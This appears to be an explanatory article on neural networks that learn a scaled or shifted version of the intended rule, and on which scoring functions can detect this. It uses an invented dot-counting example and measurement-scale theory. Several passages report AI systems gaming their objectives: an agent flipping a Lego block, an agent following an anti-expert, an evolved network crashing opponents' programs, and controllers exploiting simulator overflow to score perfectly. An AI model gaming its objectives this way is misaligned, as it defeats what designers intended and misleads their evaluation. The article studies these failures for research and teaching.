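# When a trained network learns a scaled or shifted version of the intended rule

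## What it means to learn a scaled or shifted rule

An artificial neural network is a function that takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and outputs other numbers. Its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which output each input produces, and training is a search for weights that make the outputs useful. The designers usually have a particular function in mind, called the intended rule. The learned rule is the function that the trained network actually computes, on all possible inputs and not only on the training cases.

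Sometimes a network learns a rule that differs from the intended one in a simple way, such as outputting twice the right number or the right number plus one. It computes a·f(x) + b where the designers wanted f(x). This is an affine transformation, with a as the scale and b as the offset. A network can also compute some other quantity that matches the right answer for inputs of the usual size but drifts away from it as the inputs grow. Any of these networks may have earned a top score in training. Few documented failures are literally a scaling or an offset, and most of the published evidence concerns closely related failures.

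*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training in a way that covers nearly every method. In this description, a scoring function picks from a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, based on their performance on the training data. Two functions in the family can both do well on that data and still differ on other inputs. Which one training produces then depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the method's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some functions more readily than others.

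### Fitness and reward

In the most common kind of training, the computer has the right answer for every training case. It measures how far the network's output is from that answer and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error (gradient descent). Neuroevolution and reinforcement learning can work with only a score for how well the network did.

Neuroevolution produces networks by repeated variation and selection. A run might start with a hundred networks whose weights are random, score them all, keep the best twenty, and replace the other eighty with altered and recombined copies of those twenty. It then repeats the process for many generations. The fitness function determines the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The algorithm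 breeds from the controllers that got farthest, because their offspring may walk farther still. The approach is decades old, but in *neuroevolution book*, a mailing list announcement, Miikkulainen (2025) describes his textbook as the first of its kind.

In reinforcement learning, a single agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's network to increase the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a reward function as assigning a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. Fitness, by contrast, is usually a score for a whole network after a trial. Neither reward nor fitness includes the output that the network should have given.

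### Four networks that count dots

An invented example makes the possibilities concrete. A network should look at a picture and report the number n of dots in it, where n runs from 1 to 5. In every training picture, each dot has area 1. Four networks come out of training:

| Network | What it reports | Outputs for n = 1 to 5 | Correlation with n | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 |
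| B | n + 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2n | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 11 |
| D | total dot area | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 |

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It uses each number's difference from the mean of its own list. The correlation is the sum of the products of the paired differences, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. The right answers 1 to 5 have mean 3 and differences −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. B's outputs have mean 4 and the same differences, because subtracting the mean removes the added one. C's outputs have mean 6 and differences −4, −2, 0, 2, 4. For C, the products sum to 20 and the sums of squares are 10 and 40, so the correlation is 20 divided by the square root of 400, which is 1, and the other three networks also have a correlation of 1.

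Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the output and the right answer. B is off by one every time, so its mean squared error is 1. C is off by n, so its squared errors are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which average 11. A and D make no errors on these pictures.

If the fitness function is correlation, evolution does not favor A over any of the others. If it is mean squared error (with low values counting as fit), A beats B and C but ties with D. Reinforcement learning gives this same ordering if the reward after each picture is minus the squared error. Over the five pictures, A and D each collect 0, B collects −5 and C collects −55.

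If we double the area of every dot without changing the number of dots, A, B and C give the same outputs as before. D, whose weights have not changed, now outputs 2n, double the right answer, just as C does. Its mean squared error rises from 0 to 11, although on the training pictures it was indistinguishable from a perfect counter.

### Errors hidden by the score and errors hidden by the data

Suppose the designers train with correlation and get C. The very first training picture had one dot, and the network reported two, so anyone who compared the outputs with the right answers would have seen the error. But the error did not lower the correlation used for selection, because correlation stays the same when the outputs are multiplied by any positive number or shifted by any constant. More pictures of any kind would not help, since C reports 2n on all of them and 2n always correlates perfectly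 with n. The score hides B's added one for the same reason.

D, by contrast, makes no errors on the training pictures. Its outputs there are identical to A's, so any score that depends only on those outputs must be the same for both networks. D's error appears only on pictures where number and area don't match.

The designers can expose B and C by using a different score on the pictures they already have, but to expose D they need different pictures, and may also need a suitable score. For example, if they double the area of every dot and keep measuring correlation, D outputs 2n for every picture and its correlation is still 1. If half the pictures instead have dots of area 1 and half have dots of area 2, with each number of dots equally common at both sizes, D's correlation drops to about 0.79.

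*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises, for reinforcement learning, how training data can hide the difference between two goals. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal, which is a different reward function that calls for much the same behaviour in training. A training situation is non-distinguishing if every way of acting that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so it gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing situation, some behaviour that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. In the dot example, where the two goals are "report the area" and "report the number", pictures with unit dots are non-distinguishing and pictures with larger dots are distinguishing.

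Real training stops near the optimum, not exactly at it. Their first theorem shows that a policy that pursues the proxy can therefore count as good enough even when training includes some distinguishing situations, as long as their share is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. In the dots example, suppose one picture in a hundred has doubled dots, again with all five numbers equally common. D's mean squared error over the whole training set is then 0.11, so a run that stops at the first network below 0.2 may well stop at D. The theorem shows that this can happen, not how often it does. It also assumes that the reward is right about the true goal in the distinguishing situations, which would not hold for a correlation score.

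### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Researchers already have two names for failures of this general sort, and DeepMind published an account of each. The first is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a reinforcement-learning agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face, and left it there.

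Two years later, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) gave the other account. It describes goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal. In the leading example, again from reinforcement learning, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent shared the environment with an expert that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers substituted an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that too and accumulated negative reward.

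In their longer paper, Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralisation, where it is underspecified. In specification gaming, the behaviour that scores best is not what the designers want. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback on the training cases is correct, but more than one goal fits it.

On the plainest reading, B and C under a correlation score are cases of specification gaming, because the stated objective was a high correlation and they achieve the highest possible one without reporting the number of dots. D under mean squared error is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the score correctly specified what the designers wanted and D went wrong only on new pictures. This holds even though D has no "goal" in any psychological sense, because Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. Their definition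 requires only that the outputs in the new setting can be viewed as solving some other task well, and D's outputs perfectly solve the task of reporting the total area.

That definition also requires the network to still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and D may not be. The paper provisionally takes "capable" to mean that a little tuning would enable the network to do the task. If all the new dots have area 2, halving D's output is enough. If dot sizes vary within a picture, D would need some way to tell dots apart, and a network that only adds up dark pixels may have none. In that case, D would have generalised badly without being an instance of *goal* misgeneralisation.

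B and C fit their label less well than the Lego agent does. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced a master list of cases, includes evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness functions. But it calls the category "somewhat vague" and reserves it for behaviours that are clearly hacks and not just suboptimal, and adding one to every answer is hardly a hack. B and C fit better in Lehman and colleagues' category of "misspecified fitness functions", where evolution reveals the difference between what experimenters asked for and what they thought they were asking for.

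Correlation gives B and C the same score as A. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later DeepMind paper, assigns incorrect specifications to specification gaming and underspecified ones to goal misgeneralisation, and a score on which right and wrong rules tie looks underspecified. But goal misgeneralisation in that paper involves goals that agree on the training data and differ on new data, whereas B and C already give wrong answers in training. The Lego case suggests that a tie can still count as specification gaming, because if the two blocks are equally tall, the red block's bottom face is at about the same height whether the block is flipped or properly stacked. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) avoids the difficulty by classing under-specification as a common cause of goal *misspecification*, which would include B and C.

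Whether D counts as goal misgeneralisation is disputed. Langosco and colleagues keep the term for reinforcement learning because in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples, it is hard to separate a failure of goal from a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues apply it to any learning system. They include an image classifier that was trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and that then labelled any photograph with snow in it "wolf". D is much closer to this classifier than to an agent finding its way among spheres, so whether it qualifies could depend on how the designers trained it.

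The other objection is that D's error belongs to the specification. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. On that usage, a training set in which every dot has area 1 is a faulty specification, and D has gamed it. "Outer" is a common label for a mismatch between what designers want and the objective they train on, and "inner" for a mismatch between that objective and what the system ends up doing. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* makes the stronger claim that, provided the training process optimises successfully, a failure to generalise from training to deployment is always outer. *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead classifies a failure as outer if its main cause is incorrect training rewards, and inner if its main cause is inductive biases. By that test D's failure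 is inner, since every reward it received was correct.

Official usage is now close to the plain reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the given goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Using correlation as a proxy for counting correctly is an example of misspecification, and learning to "report the area" from pictures of unit dots is an example of misgeneralisation.

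*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that, in general, one network can have both faults. For example, a fifth network, E, might report the total dot area plus one. When trained with correlation on unit dots, it gets a perfect score. Switching to mean squared error reveals the added one but not the area rule. Keeping correlation but mixing the dot sizes lowers E's score to 0.79, the same as D's, which reveals the area rule while the added one stays hidden.

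## Stating the intended rule and how the outputs are to be read

The instruction "Report the number of dots" leaves out how the answer will be used. If the number is used only to pick out the picture with the most dots, a network that always reports one too many does the job perfectly. So whether an offset or a change of unit is an error depends partly on how people or other programs will read the output. Psychologists and statisticians have argued since the 1940s about the closely related question of which changes to a set of measurements preserve their meaning.

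### Four types of scale

The usual starting point is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether human sensation could be measured. He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales into four types by the transformations that preserve each one's form.

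On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those of football players. Any new numbering will do if different players still have different numbers. On an ordinal scale, such as the one for mineral hardness, the order also matters, and any transformation that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Temperature is the standard example. Multiplying degrees Celsius by 1.8 and adding 32 gives degrees Fahrenheit, which is an affine transformation. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, since they are 68°F and 50°F. A ratio scale has a true zero, so the only harmless change is to multiply by a constant, as when converting inches to feet.

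In the dot example, network B reports n + 1 and network C reports 2n. Whether they have made a mistake depends on the type of scale that the designers wanted:

| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Is n + 1 harmless? | Is 2n harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | yes | yes |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | yes | yes |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | yes | yes |
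| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | no | yes |

Measurement theorists disagree about what kind of scale counting is. Stevens puts it foremost among the ratio scales, which would make C's doubling only a change of unit. B would still be wrong, because it reports one dot for a blank picture. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, instead call counting an absolute scale, because a collection has exactly one correct number of members. They contrast it with age, which can be measured in years or months but has to start from zero at birth. On their classification, B and C are both wrong.

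The instruction "report the number of dots" fixes the unit as one dot, so under that wording Luce and Suppes have the better classification. Stevens has a point, since people do count eggs in dozens, but someone who reports 24 eggs as "2" has to add the word "dozen". When C outputs 6 for three dots, it has correctly counted half-dots, but the output doesn't include that unit. If the designers had asked only for a number proportional to the number of dots, C would have learned what they asked for.

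Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that scale type depends on the question someone asks and on what else that person knows, and is not a property of the numbers themselves. Their best example is a raffle at a statisticians' reception, where guests received tickets numbered consecutively from 1 as they arrived. The winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket to see if she had won, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. One of the two authors, who held ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win. With data on the rate of arrivals, he could have used the gap of 70 tickets to estimate how much too early he was.

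If the organisers had started at 1,001 instead, the winning ticket would have been 1,126 and the author's 1,056. The winner, the order of arrival and the gap of 70 would have been the same. Only the estimate of attendance would have been wrong, by a thousand people.

Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that some numbers fit none of the four types. Percentages and other fractions have limits at both ends, so they can't be shifted by an arbitrary amount. Many networks output a probability, which has the same limits. Adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.95, for example, gives 1.05, which is not a valid probability.

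The disagreement is mostly about what a scale's type implies for statistics. Stevens wanted the type to limit the calculations that researchers perform, and Velleman and Wilkinson think this forbids useful work. The two sides are closer on how to find the type. Stevens's final test is to ask which transformations would leave a scale able to serve all the functions it served before. To apply this test, someone designing a network has to list the functions its outputs must serve before deciding their scale type.

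### What the reader does with the number

Ranking tolerates the most deviation from the intended rule. For pictures with 2, 5 and 3 dots, B outputs 3, 6 and 4, and C outputs 4, 10 and 6, so both rank the pictures correctly. A network that squared the number would too. The scale must be positive, because a network that output −n would reverse the order.

An offset or scale matters more when the output is compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose a program flags every picture for which the network's output is at least 4, and the designers want it to flag pictures with four or more dots. With B it also flags pictures with three dots, and with C it also flags pictures with two or three. Moving the threshold to 5 for B or 8 for C makes the program flag exactly the right pictures. The offset or scale causes errors only if the person who sets the threshold doesn't know about it.

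B's offset doesn't affect the ranking of single pictures, but it can change a ranking of totals, while C's doubling changes neither. Suppose one album has two pictures, with 5 and 4 dots, and another has five pictures, with 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 dots. The true totals are 9 and 8. C's totals are 18 and 16, so the first album still ranks higher. B's totals are 11 and 13, which reverses the order, because B adds one dot per picture and the second album has more pictures. Ranking by average would keep the correct order, since B's averages are 5.5 and 2.6 and the true ones are 4.5 and 1.6.

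Even a simple ranking can be wrong when it compares outputs from different contexts. If one office uses the accurate network A and another uses C, a picture with five dots gets a 5 in the first office and a picture with three dots gets a 6 in the second. A single network can produce the same error. Network D reports total dot area, so it outputs 4 for four dots of area 1 and 6 for three dots of area 2. It ranks pictures correctly when their dots all have the same area, but can rank them wrongly when dot area differs between pictures. The same problem could arise with reward models, which score answers to many different prompts.

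People can also start using a network's outputs differently after training. Velleman and Wilkinson retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord in which a professor sells students football numbers meant only as labels. When the freshmen complain that theirs are unusually low, a statistician averages the numbers to test the complaint. Similarly, designers might build a network to sort pictures, and a colleague might later add up its scores. An offset that nobody had reason to correct then becomes an error, although the network has not changed.

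### Can a decoder put it right?

One view is that B and C have learned everything that matters, because their outputs carry all the information about n and a decoder (a fixed rule for converting the output) can restore the intended number. The opposing view is that an output of 6 for three dots is false and will mislead anyone who reads it as the number of dots.

If a network outputs y = a·n + b for a picture of n dots, and a is not zero, the decoder can recover the number as n = (y − b)/a. Two pictures with different known numbers of dots are enough to find both constants. C outputs 2 for one dot and 8 for four, so a is (8 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 2 and b is 0. A third picture can be used to check whether the error is affine. A network that squares the number outputs 1 for one dot and 16 for four, which gives a = 5 and b = −4. With those constants, the output for three dots would be 11, but the network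 outputs 9.

Velleman and Wilkinson describe a thought experiment by the statistician John Tukey that supports the same conclusion. A miscalibrated postal balance ranks parcels correctly, but its readings do not behave as weights should. Tukey advised transforming the readings back into well-behaved weights. Nobody would conclude from the readings that weights can only be ranked.

A deeper argument for the decoder view is familiar from the philosophy of computation. Take an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low voltage does, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. On this argument, a device computes no particular function until someone has said how to read its outputs, so there is no fact about whether C is wrong apart from a convention for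 reading C.

Engineers often build such conventions into their systems. Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to turn numerals into the numbers they stand for, from 1 to 99. The network read a numeral piece by piece (ten, plus, eight) and produced a value between 0 and 1. The program drew a prediction from around that value and multiplied it by 100. A network that has learned the task perfectly thus outputs 0.15 for fifteen, one hundredth of the intended number. This output is correct because the multiplication is part of the system, and the reward depends on the result after multiplying. An exact prediction gets a reward of 1, one that is off by one gets about 0.61, and answering 30 for fifteen gets almost nothing.

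The decoder view has limits, and D is the clearest example. D outputs 4 both for four small dots and for two large ones, so no rule applied to the output alone can recover the number of dots, however simple the relation looked in training. A restricted output range can also destroy information. If C's output could not exceed 5, it would give 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5 for one to five dots, and a 5 could mean three, four or five.

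It is also not enough for the output to carry all the information about the dots. A network that copied its picture into one very long number would meet that standard, but the decoder would have to do all the counting. We can credit the network with the rule only if the decoder is much simpler than the task, and it helps if the designers choose the decoder's form before they see the outputs. A decoder with only two constants, a scale and a shift, is simple enough.

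The literal view is right about readers who have no decoder. A person who sees "68" on a Fahrenheit thermometer and takes it to be in Celsius is badly wrong about the weather, even though the reading contains the correct temperature in another form. But the view goes too far if it condemns every relabelled output, since someone who only wants to find the picture with the most dots loses nothing by using C. It seems best to treat the decoder as part of the intended rule. C is then correct if the designers have written down that the output is in half-dots and everyone who uses it knows this. If they have written "number of dots" and plan to add the outputs to counts made by hand, C is wrong until someone halves its outputs.

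Velleman and Wilkinson quote a related remark by the psychologist Louis Guttman: "Permission is not required in data analysis." Guttman wanted a loss function instead, which specifies how much to penalize each kind of error. If overcounting by one carries no penalty, B is as good as A. A fitness function is one way to specify the penalties, though they may not match the ones the designers have in mind.

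### Number words that agents develop themselves

Some outputs have no literal reading that could be wrong. In *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson (2021) trained pairs of networks to communicate numbers using words that initially had no meaning. They used a signalling game named after the philosopher David Lewis. In each round, a sender received a number from 1 to 20 and chose one of ten words. A listener received only the word and guessed the number. Both received the same reward, which was higher for closer guesses.

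The researchers tried three rewards, all of which gave 1 for a correct guess. For a guess that was off by one, the linear reward gave 0.95, the inverse reward 0.5 and the exponential reward about 0.37. For each reward they trained 6,000 separate pairs of agents, with small numbers coming up far more often than large ones, roughly as in English text. They then trained further sets of 6,000 pairs with other frequencies. Each agent was a small network with 50 hidden neurons, and each pair had 10,000 updates of 100 rounds.

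The agents developed systems that lost close to the least possible information about the number being communicated, given how many words they used. The systems also resembled those of human languages with equally few number words. Some had sharp boundaries, like "one, two, three, more than three", and others were approximate, like "a few" and "many". The agents' words tended to be slightly less precise than human ones for small numbers, especially under the linear reward. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that this reward may be too high for near misses.

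The reward depends on the number and the guess, not the word. If both agents swapped their third word for their seventh throughout, they would earn exactly as much as before. The words therefore form a nominal scale, and it would be meaningless to say that a sender was off by one word. They are purely a convention that this sender and this listener learned together, so a listener from a different pair would have no reason to understand them. The guess, however, has to match the original number on the ordinary number line, and a listener that always guessed one too high would lose reward every time.

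The experiment also separates relabelling from loss of information. With ten words for twenty numbers, some words have to cover several numbers, and no decoder can tell from such a word alone which number was meant. In the approximate systems, words for larger numbers were vaguer. A model in which a word's spread is a fixed fraction of its average number fitted these systems well. The fraction was 0.31 for the linear and inverse rewards and 0.44 for the exponential reward.

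Silvi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, extended the game to numerals built from parts, as "twenty-three" is built from two times ten plus three. The speaker turned such an expression into a message, and both agents earned a reward only if the listener named the exact number, from 1 to 50. Occasionally the program made a small change to the set of digits and multipliers, had the agents try both versions, and kept the one with which they communicated better. The researchers ran each of eight inefficient starting systems twice. Two runs from the same system could end in different languages, although both tended towards an efficient balance between few basic words and short numerals.

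In both signalling experiments, the designers never wanted particular words, so neither is a case of a network missing its intended rule. The experiments show how much an output can vary without any loss when the reader is trained along with the writer. A person reading a dot counter's output has had no such training and will read "6" in its ordinary sense.

How a network represents numbers at its output also affects what "off by one" means during training. Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues contrast their design, in which the output is a position on a line, with earlier ones that had a separate output for each number. Separate outputs have no inherent order, so the network could learn that 15 is near 16 only if the reward was higher for closer answers. If only exact answers were rewarded, an answer off by one was treated the same as an answer off by thirty.

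### Outputs with no stated range

Stating the unit and the zero doesn't settle how large an output may be. Lehman and colleagues describe two cases in which evolution exploited very large numbers. Neither is an affine error, but both are relevant because the trouble came from how another program handled the number.

The first took place in 1997, in a graduate class taught by Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin. The final project was a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched possible moves, but one entry was a neural network produced by neuroevolution. It took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move. To allow a wide range of coordinates, its designers used output units with an exponential activation function, so each fixed increase in a unit's input multiplied its output by a constant factor.

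Such a unit produces enormous numbers from small inputs. With the ordinary exponential function, an input of 3 gives about 20 and an input of 10 gives about 22,000. A program that stores every square out to 22,000 in both directions must store about 485 million squares. The opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include whatever move the network made. The network evolved to name an extremely distant square straight away, which won many games because the opponents' programs ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

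No decoder would turn that distant square into a good move. Selection had rewarded the distance itself, so even if dividing the coordinates by a million might bring the move back near the other pieces, there is no reason to expect it to land anywhere useful. If the rules had set a range, requiring each move to fall within, say, twenty squares of an existing piece, this way of winning would not have existed.

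In the other case, the evolved programs were trees of arithmetic and other functions, not neural networks. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Robert Feldt, 1998) describes an attempt to evolve software that brakes a landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software sets the brake pressure on two drums that hold tape attached to the cable. For every 10 metres of cable, the programs calculated a new pressure from how much cable had run out and how fast the drum was turning. A simulator then worked out the resulting forces, and the fitness function penalised stopping too far along, more than 360 kilonewtons of force in the cable or tape, more than 2.8 g on the pilot, and too much force on the aircraft's structure. A perfect program had a total penalty of zero.

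According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. By comparison, the best of the 80 controllers in the 1998 paper still failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The controllers were producing a force too large for the memory set aside for it, so the stored value rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its last 9. The simulator then treated the force as zero, calculated no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave a perfect score.

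In Stevens's terms, the stored force was no longer even an ordinal measure of the real one, because a force beyond the limit was stored as a lower value than a gentle one. An affine transformation with a positive scale always preserves order. The fault was also in how the controller's output was read, not in the controller's unit or zero. Feldt's 1998 paper warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it judges every program, which makes it a single point of failure.

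Requirements on the forces offer no protection if the calculation of those forces can overflow. They can also mislead engineers who use the results to revise the design. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, tested 400 evolved controllers and found that none exceeded the limit on cable force. Feldt took this as a hint that the system might manage with a weaker and cheaper cable, but that follows only if the simulator records a very large force as a very large number.

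## Choosing the score: what common fitness measures cannot detect

Once designers have decided which changes to a network's outputs would be harmless, they can compare that list with the score's invariance, the set of changes that leave the score the same. Selection cannot remove an error that matters but doesn't change the score. It may also discard a network that has learned everything except the unit or the zero, if the score drops for those errors even when they are harmless.

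### Scores for numerical answers

In the proofs below, t is the right answer for a training case and y is the network's output.

Squared error is not invariant under any rule that changes a network's outputs. If a rule changes an output y to a different number z, and y was the right answer, the squared error on that case rises from 0 to (z − y)². A network with a mean squared error of zero therefore gives the right answer on every training case.

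A mean squared error above zero is less informative. Zhu, Yang and Jerby (2024), in *Gradient Aligned Regression via Pairwise Losses*, point out that a network with the same error on every case can tie with one whose errors vary, although subtracting a constant would make the first network perfect. They split the score into two parts:

mean squared error = variance of the errors + (mean error)²

On the five training pictures, network C, which reports 2n, has errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their variance is 2 and their mean is 3, so the mean squared error is 2 + 3² = 11. Network B, which reports n + 1, has an error of 1 on every picture, so the variance is 0 and its whole score comes from the mean. The variance alone could serve as a score, and no constant offset would change it.

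The correlation in the dot example is Pearson's correlation, r. If we replace every output y with a·y + b, subtracting the mean removes b. Scaling by a multiplies the sum of products in the numerator by a and the square root in the denominator by |a|, so r stays the same if a is positive and changes sign if a is negative. Pearson correlation is therefore unaffected by any positive scale or any offset, and squared correlation is also unaffected by a flipped sign.

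The correlation r stays the same for every possible list of right answers only if the outputs are shifted, multiplied by a positive number, or both. Suppose two lists of outputs, y and z, have the same correlation with every possible list of right answers. One such list is y itself, and its correlation with itself is 1, so z must also have a correlation of 1 with y. That happens only when the paired values lie on a rising straight line, so z = a·y + b with a positive.

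For a ratio scale, such as length, the designers would want a score that changes when the outputs are shifted but not when they are multiplied by a positive number. The angle between outputs and right answers has this property. The outputs on all the training cases can be treated as the coordinates of one arrow, and the right answers as the coordinates of another. The cosine of the angle between them has the same formula as correlation, but without subtracting the means. Doubling the outputs makes the arrow longer without turning it, so C's angle is zero, while B's is about 5.8 degrees. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo, 2026) uses this angle to decide when to stop adding terms to a formula, because the angle's range doesn't depend on the units of the data. The method still fits the terms by squared error, so the formula does learn the scale.

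Rank correlation replaces each number with its rank and correlates the ranks. An increasing function doesn't change the ranks, so a network that outputs n² instead of n for the numbers 1 to 5 gets a perfect rank correlation. Its Pearson correlation is about 0.98. Pearson correlation can detect the squaring in principle, but a training run that stops when the correlation reaches 0.95 would not correct it.

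### Scores for categories

A network can instead have a separate output for each possible answer. Suppose ours has one for each whole number up to 25, and its answer is the number whose output is largest. Accuracy is the share of pictures on which that answer is right. For each picture, it depends only on which output is largest, so doubling every output doesn't change it. But if the network's *answer* is always one too high, its accuracy is zero.

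Softmax cross-entropy is the usual training score for classification networks. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs, or logits, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the score unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power c, which cancels. The constant can even differ from one input to another. No other change preserves all the probabilities, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Doubling the logits therefore usually changes the score. With logits of 1 and 0, the first answer has a probability of 0.73, and doubling them raises it to 0.88.

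Best-match label scoring is for networks that sort inputs into groups without being given the groups' names. The scoring program tries every one-to-one pairing of the network's labels with the correct ones and keeps the accuracy of the best pairing. Because it tries every pairing, swapping the network's labels doesn't change the score. This method would suit the number words that Carlsson's agents invented, but it would also give B and C perfect scores.

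Mutual information measures how much an output reveals about the right answer. To calculate it, we divide the probability of each combination of output and right answer by the product of their separate probabilities, then take the logarithm. Mutual information is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities of the combinations. A one-to-one recoding renames the outputs without changing any of these probabilities, so the mutual information stays the same.

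If the numbers 1 to 5 are equally common, the highest possible mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A network can reach this maximum without counting. For example, given ten different pictures, two for each number, a network could assign each picture its own serial number from 1 to 10. The serial number determines the number of dots, so the mutual information is at its maximum. Under best-match scoring, this network gets only 50%, because each right answer can be paired with only one of its two serial numbers.

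The table lists these invariances and shows which wrong rules would get a perfect score. The last column is for a network that counts in reverse order, with an output of 5 for one dot and 1 for five dots.

| Score | Changes that never alter it | n + 1 perfect? | 2n perfect? | n² perfect? | 6 − n perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | none | no | no | no | no |
| Variance of errors | any offset | yes | no | no | no |
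| Angle | positive scale | no | yes | no | no |
| Pearson correlation | positive scale, any offset | yes | yes | no | no |
| Squared correlation | any scale except zero, any offset | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rank correlation | any increasing function | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Accuracy by largest output | any change that keeps the same output largest | no | no | no | no |
| Softmax cross-entropy | one constant added to all of a picture's logits | no | no | no | no |
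| Best-match labels | any relabelling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mutual information | any one-to-one recoding | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Stevens's scale types can guide the choice of score. Pearson correlation suits interval scales, rank correlation suits ordinal scales, and best-match scoring suits nominal scales. Squared error is a natural fit for counts, where even the unit is fixed. Reinforcement learning also has invariances, but they apply to the reward values rather than the network's outputs.

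### Correlation as squared error after rescaling

There is a good reason to use correlation even when the scale and offset matter. Suppose we may multiply all of a network's outputs by one constant a and add another constant b before measuring the error, and we pick the two constants that make the mean squared error smallest. The error on each case is t − a·y − b. By the split above, the mean squared error is the variance of these errors plus the square of their mean. The constant b affects only the mean, so the best b is the one that makes the mean zero, which is mean(t) − a·mean(y). That leaves the variance:

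Var(t − a·y) = Var(t) − 2a·Cov(t, y) + a²·Var(y)

Here Cov, the covariance, is the average product of the paired differences from the mean. The expression is quadratic in a, and its lowest point is at a = Cov(t, y)/Var(y). Putting that value back in gives

Var(t) − Cov(t, y)²/Var(y) = Var(t)(1 − r²),

because r² is Cov(t, y)² divided by Var(t)·Var(y). Var(t) depends only on the right answers, so it is the same for every network. Ranking networks by squared correlation is therefore the same as ranking them by squared error after each has had its best rescaling.

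Network D reports total dot area. On the mixed set, where half the pictures have dots of area 1 and half have dots of area 2, its mean squared error is 5.5. The variance of the right answers is 2 and r² is about 0.62, so the best scale and shift reduce the error to 2 × 0.38, or about 0.76. For C, the best scale and shift reduce the error from 11 to 0, which no single pair of constants can do for D.

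### Evolved formulas

The best evidence on correlation as a fitness function comes from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data points. The usual method is genetic programming, which evolves formulas through variation and selection. The results below are about formulas, not neural networks.

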